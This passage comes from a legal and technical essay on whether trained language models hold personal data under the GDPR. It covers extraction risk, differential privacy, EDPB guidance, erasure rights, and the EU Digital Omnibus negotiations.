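Brännvall and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE show that passing a membership inference test may be only weak evidence that a model is anonymous. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, running it on 1,000 training records will produce about one flag even if the model leaks nothing, and a few real leaks would not stand out. Many tests also report averages, which can hide the few people most at risk. The researchers want testers to validate their methods first on cases where the answer is known, for example by planting artificial records in the training data.

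The developer should also document who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the measures were effective, it may find that the developer has breached its duty under Article 5(2) to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model. The duty applies even when the developer aims to produce an anonymous model, because training on personal data is itself processing.

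Two decisions from 2023, both discussed by Stalla-Bourdillon, suggest how strict authorities can be, although neither concerned an AI model. The French health website Doctissimo claimed to have anonymised its users' quiz answers. Its contractor had replaced the IP addresses with codes calculated from them, but Doctissimo could have reversed the coding by trying every possible address, since their number is limited. The French authority rejected the argument that nobody had demonstrated a risk. In Italy, the company Thin collected patient data from family doctors. It blocked any record that fewer than ten patients shared and submitted a report on re-identification tests, but the Italian authority held that the data was not anonymous.

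### How small is "insignificant"?

The EDPB gives no number. A short calculation shows why a figure for one attempt would not be enough. Suppose that a model reproduces somebody's record in a single sampled answer with probability $q$, and that the answers are independent. The chance of at least one hit in $n$ answers is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=0.001$, the chance is 0.1 per cent in a single answer, about 63 per cent after 1,000 answers and 95 per cent after 3,000. At the price per query that Nasr and colleagues paid in their ChatGPT attack, 3,000 queries would cost about two cents.

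*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) bases a measurement method on this formula. The usual test checks a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. In one of the paper's examples, the model got 36 tokens right and then went wrong because the correct token was only the second most likely. With random sampling, the same model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole passage, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

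The researchers tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron. The usual method extracted 1.3 per cent of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04 per cent. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent. Lucky guessing explains little of this. When the researchers required a 90 per cent chance of success within 500,000 attempts, the smaller model could produce 4.4 per cent of its training passages but only 0.3 per cent of emails it had never seen.

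The usual test can also overstate the risk. A user who gets fewer than ten attempts and wants near certainty would extract almost nothing. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no threshold, because what is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be tolerable for personal details. They suggest that a provider could limit queries so that an attacker runs out of attempts before extracting the text. A query limit doesn't help once the parameters are available for download.

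The formula leaves out several things that matter in law. With $q=0.001$, about three of the 3,000 answers would be correct, and the attacker has to recognise which ones. This may be feasible for a phone number but impossible for a rumour about someone's health. The method also assumes that the attacker has the true beginning of the passage, which a stranger may not have. On the other hand, it covers only one prompt and one fairly weak kind of attacker, so someone with a better prompt or direct access to the parameters might have a much higher $q$. The value of $q$ also differs from person to person, and the law protects each of them.

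### Too strict, too vague, or both?

Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird make both complaints in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. They say the board sets a high bar for developers of every size, and ask how an attack on a model can count as a legal means of identification under *Breyer*. They also counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expect the national authorities to reach different results.

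Some of the vagueness comes from the drafting. In paragraph 38 of the opinion, the EDPB asks for sufficient evidence that personal data "cannot be extracted" with reasonable means and that no output relates to people in the training data. Read alone, this sounds close to a demand for zero risk. In paragraph 43, the board asks only for an insignificant likelihood of such extraction or output. Paragraph 43 is the better guide because it is the board's own summary and matches the CJEU's wording.

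Paragraph 29 is harder to apply. In it, the board says that a model can never be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data about people in the training set. Examples are a model that imitates a particular person's voice and any model designed to answer with personal data from its training when asked about a specific person. It is unclear whether the rule covers general chatbots, because their developers design them to answer questions of all kinds, including questions about politicians and actors. Stalla-Bourdillon describes the rule as apparently subjective, because it depends on what the designer intended.

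The classification may make little difference for general chatbots. A model that reliably gives Donald Trump's birthday without a web search, as GPT-4o did in Rosenthal's test, would fail the query half of the ordinary test anyway. So the complaint about the high bar is largely justified for models trained on the web, and the result for them is fairly clear. The vagueness matters more for narrower models, such as one that a hospital trains on its own reports and shares with other hospitals.

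France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes a similar view. Its *AI and GDPR* says that some models are anonymous but that others, such as large language models, may contain personal data. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives model providers a method for determining whether the GDPR applies to their model. As in the EDPB's opinion, the answer depends on whether personal data could be extracted from the model by means reasonably likely to be used.

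### Can differential privacy meet the test?

Differential privacy is the most promising technical route, because its guarantee does not depend on which attack someone tries. In its basic form, the definition compares two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. For a training procedure $M$ and every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

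The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less difference the record can make. In practice, developers limit how far each example can change the parameters and add random noise at every training step. Many versions allow a tiny probability that the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails.

The obvious candidate for anonymity is VaultGemma, a model with about one billion parameters from Google's Gemma family. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with a formal guarantee of differential privacy. Its developers detected no memorization, exact or approximate, but they acknowledge that models trained without differential privacy are still more useful.

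It is less clear whether VaultGemma is legally anonymous. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the guarantee applies to each training sequence (a stretch of text) and covers only the pretraining data. The GDPR protects people, and a person can appear in many sequences. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, one sequence can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7. For somebody who appears in ten sequences, the limit is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. The person's actual influence may be far smaller, but the guarantee does not prove that.

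Widely reported facts are also a problem, because differential privacy allows a model to learn what many sequences have in common, and that can include a politician's date of birth. If VaultGemma can give such a date, it has the same difficulty as other chatbots with the words "any data subject". The guarantee also does not cover personal data that a company adds later through fine-tuning.

Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set an official value for $\varepsilon$. For people who appear in a single sequence, the evidence of anonymity is stronger for VaultGemma than for any other model discussed here. That is not yet enough to say that a language model has met the EDPB's test for everyone in its training data.

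Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) consider differential privacy too damaging to accuracy for much practical use. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* proposes another way to specialise BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words, on medical or legal texts. Software first lists names, other direct identifiers and every word that occurs in only one person's documents. The model is then never trained to predict a word on the list. They report good privacy and usefulness, and designed the method with the EDPB's opinion in mind. But it does not address personal data that the original model memorized before specialisation, and a combination of words that each occur in two patients' files may still identify one of them.

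### The draft guidelines of July 2026

The EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. The draft updates the 2014 opinion and renames its criteria. "No Record Isolation" means the data contains no combination of attributes unique to one person. "No Linkage" means nobody can connect its records to other information about the same people. "No Inference" means nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

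If the data meets all three, the EDPB says in some places that it can "safely" be considered anonymous and in others only that it may be. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) also notes this inconsistency. If the data fails one, the holder has to analyse further whether anyone is identifiable.

Only a few paragraphs deal with AI models. The board treats a model as aggregated data that represents correlations in the original information, and a prompt as a way of drawing inferences from it. If a prompt yields a specific and meaningful inference about someone, the model fails the third criterion. Hamburg similarly describes a model as a set of statistical relationships, but the board uses this description to explain how a model can reveal personal data.

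An inference is meaningful only if it relies on the data and could affect the person's rights or interests. An inference from general knowledge or patterns in the population does not count. In the board's example, someone may infer that Connor likes green from the statement that green is a popular colour, but that does not make the statement personal data about Connor. This exclusion helps developers whose models guess a person's traits from a name. It probably does not cover a politician's birthday, because a widely known fact about one person is not a pattern in the population.

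To check whether an inference relies on someone's data, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions, one made with that person's records and one without. This is easy for a spreadsheet, but for a large language model it would mean training a second model for every person tested. Differential privacy limits how much the two versions can differ, so it seems the natural substitute, but Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft does not mention it. The draft also does not make clear whether the data to assess is the model's parameters or its answers.

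The draft also offers two ways of applying the criteria. The assessor can examine what each relevant holder could realistically do (the contextual approach), or ignore differences between holders and ask whether identification is possible at all (the simplified approach). The simplified approach is a cautious shortcut that does not make the law stricter, so a complainant cannot use it to prove that a model contains personal data.

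The contextual approach follows *EDPS v SRB*, so a hospital's model could be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for a partner that has only restricted access and no additional information. If a cloud company stores the model on the hospital's behalf, however, the EDPB assesses the model from the hospital's perspective, even if the company itself has no additional information.

The draft makes the test easier to meet for a holder with limited means, though it leaves the threshold unchanged. One of the board's examples also helps developers. In it, an attacker infers salaries from a staff dataset and gets one employee's right, but can only guess which one. The board does not count this as successful identification. By the same reasoning, three correct answers among 3,000 would not count either if the attacker could not recognise them.

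The draft is, if anything, stricter for models that anyone can download. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of gathering the information needed for attacks and running them. It also wants assessors to consider foreseeable advances in technology, which matters most when the developer can no longer recall copies of the model.

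## What changes for individuals, developers and deployers if a model holds personal data?

In the Hamburg paper's example, someone types their own name into a chatbot that a company or public authority runs on a language model, and the chatbot gives false information about them. The GDPR lets people see the personal data an organisation has about them (Article 15), have it corrected (Article 16) and, on certain grounds, have it erased (Article 17). HmbBfDI says that the person can use these rights against the organisation only for the chatbot's input and output, and that the model itself doesn't have to meet the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

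If the model also contains personal data, the same rights extend further:

| Right | If only inputs and outputs count | If the model counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The prompt, the answer and any stored copy of them | Also what the model contains about the person, as far as anyone can find it |
| Rectification | A corrected answer or record | Also a correction to the model |
| Erasure | Deletion of the stored conversation | Also removal from the parameters, if one of the grounds in Article 17 applies |

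The practical difference may be small in a dispute with a chatbot's operator, because even on Hamburg's view the operator is responsible for every new answer. If the chatbot makes a false claim about someone, deleting that conversation is not enough if it will repeat the claim to the next user. The difference is greater for a developer or host that only keeps a copy of the model, because on Hamburg's view that company has nothing to disclose, correct or erase.

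A false answer does not prove that the model stores the falsehood. If the model made it up while generating the answer, there may be no stored claim to erase, even if the model contains other facts about the person. Bortnikov and Gosten, who work for Germany's federal data protection commissioner, note that such inventions make it harder to infer a model's contents from its answers. This inference is harder still for an organisation without access to the training data.

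Two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb closely resemble the Hamburg case. In April 2024, noyb complained in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could block answers to certain prompts, such as the person's name, but could not correct the date. In March 2025, noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself and got the false answer that he had murdered two of his children. By then ChatGPT was searching the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb still asked the authority to order changes to the model because the false information might remain in it. Under Hamburg's view, a request to correct the model would fail at the outset.

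Regulators supervise some AI products before anyone can complain about them. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission is their lead authority under the GDPR. The commission's report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how it advised companies on AI products between 2021 and 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, usually before launch, and the process is separate from formal inquiries. The advice can improve a product but is unlikely to lead to a public ruling on whether a particular model contains personal data.

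### Erasing one person from a model

An organisation can delete a customer from a database by removing their record. Bortnikov and Gosten explain that a language model represents personal data abstractly in its parameters, which rules out such a precise deletion. Nolte and colleagues edited a fact in GPT-J, but the original fact came back when they reworded the question.

The surest method is to delete the person's data from the training set and retrain the model. Respondents to a consultation by the German federal commissioner considered that this would take too many resources to do for individual requests. Some suggested removing the data before the next scheduled training run. That would help with future versions, but the current model would stay in use until then, and copies that others had downloaded would not change.

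Filters are much cheaper and can stop a chatbot from giving out a phone number or answering questions about a particular name. A developer can also train a model to withhold such information. The respondents called this treating the symptoms, though they saw it as the only practical option at present. A filter that blocks the name Mia Müller also affects every other Mia Müller, including those who want people to find them. A narrower filter may miss a question that describes the person without naming her.

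Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. In January 2026, Bortnikov and Gosten reported that respondents considered it still experimental and thought reliable deletion inside a model was hardly possible. One respondent compared the problem to removing Mickey Mouse. Even if a developer deleted every official picture, the model might still retain information about the character from all the copies and references. The same could happen with a politician mentioned in thousands of documents. The objection is weaker for someone whose address appears on a single page.

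Checking whether unlearning worked is also difficult, because ordinary tests may find little in a model that still has the data in its parameters. This happened with ChatGPT before researchers devised an attack on it. A developer would therefore also have to try reworded prompts, repeated sampling and direct attacks on the parameters.

The EDPB suggests several ways to make people's rights easier to exercise. A developer could wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object first, or let them opt out without giving a reason. It could also let people report that a model has memorized their data and explain how to reproduce the output, so that the developer has a concrete case on which to test unlearning. The EDPB lists these as additional safeguards, but does not say that a filter or an unlearning method fulfils a valid erasure request.

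Timing matters most for the right to object under Article 21. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls this right largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. The law firm Osborne Clarke sees a similar problem for employers, who will be unable to keep the data of employees who object out of chatbots and AI agents once these tools are as common at work as email. Objecting is therefore most useful before training, when many people do not yet know that a developer has their data.

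### Does unlawful training taint later use?

Suppose a company deploys a model and then learns that the developer had no legal basis for the personal data it trained on. HmbBfDI holds only the developer responsible and says that the company may keep using the model. This makes sense if the model contains no personal data, because the company then never handles the data that the developer misused.

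The EDPB agrees with that conclusion if the model really is anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of such a model, so the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The company still needs a legal basis for processing any personal data its users type in, but the developer's breach does not make that processing unlawful.

The board's other two scenarios concern models that are not anonymous. In the first, the developer also deploys the model. If an authority orders the developer to delete the unlawfully processed data, the developer can no longer use that data in the deployed model. Otherwise, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach affects later use. The breach is particularly relevant if the developer relies on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). This legal basis allows a controller to use personal data without consent if it needs the data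 for a lawful purpose and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose.

In the second scenario, another company acquires the model. Authorities should examine whether this deployer appropriately checked that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. The deployer should ask where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires a declaration that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB says that this declaration may not be conclusive.

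This duty is a burden for small deployers because developers rarely publish their training data in full. A bank with a legal department can send a developer a questionnaire and may get answers, whereas a small business that downloads a free model may have only a short description of it. However, the board's examples are mostly things a deployer can look up or ask about, and the board does not expect equally deep checks in every case.

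Authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict processing or order the erasure of part of the training data. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. They may consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. An authority might therefore accept retraining instead of ordering the developer to erase the model. National law can add restrictions, such as an Italian provision cited by the EDPB that prohibits the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

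It is unclear whether an authority can order the deletion of an anonymous model that was trained unlawfully. The EDPB says that authorities may still take corrective measures against the unlawful training, and refers to its general list, which includes erasing the model. But it also says that the breach should not affect the model's later operation, which is hard to reconcile with deletion. Everyone except the original developer still has a clear incentive to seek good evidence that a model is anonymous, because a deployer that can rely on such evidence faces far less legal risk from how someone else trained it.

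### Hosting and downloading open models

HmbBfDI also says that when an authority or company runs a language model on its own server as an internal knowledge tool, storing the model there is "not relevant under data protection law". The organisation must still respect people's rights over inputs and outputs, and should use both the developer's safeguards and its own filters against extraction.

An organisation that downloads a model containing personal data needs a legal basis before anyone uses it, and should check how the developer trained it. If someone in the training data makes a valid erasure request, the organisation can delete its whole copy of the model but probably can't remove only that person's data. These obligations may not apply to an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying anyone from its copy, because under CJEU case law the same data can be personal for one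 holder and not for another.

A website that offers such models for download could also be processing personal data. It may be a controller or only store files on behalf of those who upload them, depending on what it does. The EDPB asks authorities to determine these roles first. If the developer later has to correct or erase data, Article 19 may require it to inform those who received the model. A developer could feasibly inform ten business customers, but not thousands of anonymous users who have copied the file.

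A company that uses a model through an online interface is in a better position than one that runs an open model, because it doesn't hold the parameters and the developer can change the model or its filters for all customers at once. When weighing legitimate interest, the EDPB counts it in the deployer's favour if the model has restrictions that the deployer cannot get round. Open models have a privacy advantage, because a company can keep its users' prompts on its own server. But if an open model contains personal data, its deployer takes on more of the responsibility and is less able to fix the problem.

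### What organisations told the German regulator

Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) invited submissions on practical experience with these problems from 10 July to 31 August 2025. Commissioner Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider said in the announcement that she wanted to avoid unrealistic and unclear regulations (BfDI, 2025). Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results in January 2026, based on 30 submissions. Associations supplied 36 per cent of them, companies 17 per cent, academia 13 per cent, law firms and public bodies 10 per cent each, and civil society groups and private individuals 7 per cent each.

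Twenty submissions supported a risk-based assessment, while only five said models are always anonymous and five said they never are. Public bodies were among both groups of five. One said it generally treats language models as not anonymous because the conditions for anonymity are hardly realistic in practice. Another said a language model is always anonymous because it is a mathematical abstraction.

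Opinions on the risk of extraction were more evenly divided. Of those who answered, 37 per cent called the risk real or high, and some of them said that extraction takes relatively little effort. Another 27 per cent called it low, arguing that data can be extracted only about public figures, who have different expectations of privacy. The contact details of private individuals recovered from GPT-2 contradict the first claim. Another 16 per cent thought that security measures reduce the risk, 11 per cent said that it varies, and 9 per cent denied that the extracted text is personal data.

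On individual rights, 76 per cent favoured measures at the level of the AI system, such as filters. Another 16 per cent said it was impossible to determine whether a person was affected. Machine unlearning and a change in the law each received 4 per cent.

These percentages measure opinions, mostly from businesses, not how often models leak personal data. Companies that deploy language models have an obvious reason to prefer filters to retraining. The low figure for unlearning is still informative, because developers would benefit greatly from a cheap method that worked.

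### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The part that delayed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR, three of which matter for language models, are still under negotiation.

The first proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person using means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a potential later recipient could. This might have helped organisations that host or pass on models without having the training data. The second would confirm legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for developing and operating AI. In the third, the Commission proposed a new exception to the GDPR's ban on processing "special categories" of data, such as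 health information and political opinions. It would apply when such data is left over in training sets or models.

The wording of the third change is directly relevant to the dispute with Hamburg. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces a version under which a controller that finds sensitive data in its training sets "or in the AI system or AI model" must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the controller must instead prevent the data from being used in outputs or reaching third parties. The Commission's explanatory recital, which Pinsent Masons quotes, gives the example of data "memorised" in a model that the developer would have to re-engineer. Another recital says that models may retain personal data "in some instances".

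The proposed duty to remove personal data from models implies that some models contain it, since the duty would otherwise be pointless. This agrees with the EDPB's position and contradicts Hamburg's. It does not imply that every model contains personal data, and a proposal cannot settle what the current GDPR means.

The exception would also make filters a lawful second-best solution for sensitive data. It would lift the ban on processing such data, but its text does not limit the right to erasure. It would be hard to use for open models, because a developer that publishes the parameters makes whatever they contain available to third parties and can't control the outputs of downloaded copies.

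The member states made the conditions more precise in the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under this draft, the exception covers only sensitive data that is present incidentally, not what users type into prompts. The controller must document why it cannot erase the data and show that its protective measures work.

In June, the Council's chair at the time objected to two of the Commission's ideas. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital): Presidency note* (2026) said that a definition of personal data that depends on each organisation's capabilities could weaken safeguards and complicate enforcement. It also rejected a separate article on AI and legitimate interest, because the article could prejudge how authorities weigh the interests in individual cases. A recital would mention the point instead. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel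 to the Referee* (2026) complained that this moved much of the reform into non-binding recitals and EDPB guidance.

On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data but brings the AI article back as Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and safeguards and the right to object apply whichever legal basis they use. Companies must delete leftover sensitive data that they find or, if this is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. Under a new article on pseudonymisation, coded data is not personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind it.

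### Supporters, critics and the state of negotiations

*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, says that confirming legitimate interest as a legal basis removes legal uncertainty that has held back European AI development, though other parts of the package could create new uncertainty. EAIF (2026) argues that overbroad interpretations of personal data and unclear legal bases burden European AI start-ups more than the risks justify. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government chaired the talks in October, expects lower compliance costs and more innovation.

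The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, consider the AI article unnecessary. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they note in their joint opinion that the EDPB's opinion on AI models had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal basis. They also want the scope of the sensitive-data exception clarified.

Digital rights groups go further. EDRi (2026) fears that the article could create a presumption that extensive reuse of data is legal, and objects that sensitive data could remain in AI systems where removal is considered disproportionate. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". The group also says that the text would automatically make AI processing lawful, which seems overstated because, as Cornelißen notes, a company would still have to weigh its interests against those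 of the people concerned. But the worry has some basis, since the Council itself had warned in a June note that such an article might influence this weighing.

Reports conflict on how Germany voted. According to noyb, Germany supported the position, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account is more specific and cites government sources for Germany's reservations. These reservations included the lack of an impact assessment, so a German "no" would not necessarily mean opposition to the AI article.

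The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks paused after a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. On 19 November 2026 a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH urged lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). In October Rudl reported that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can't start negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission until it has done so.
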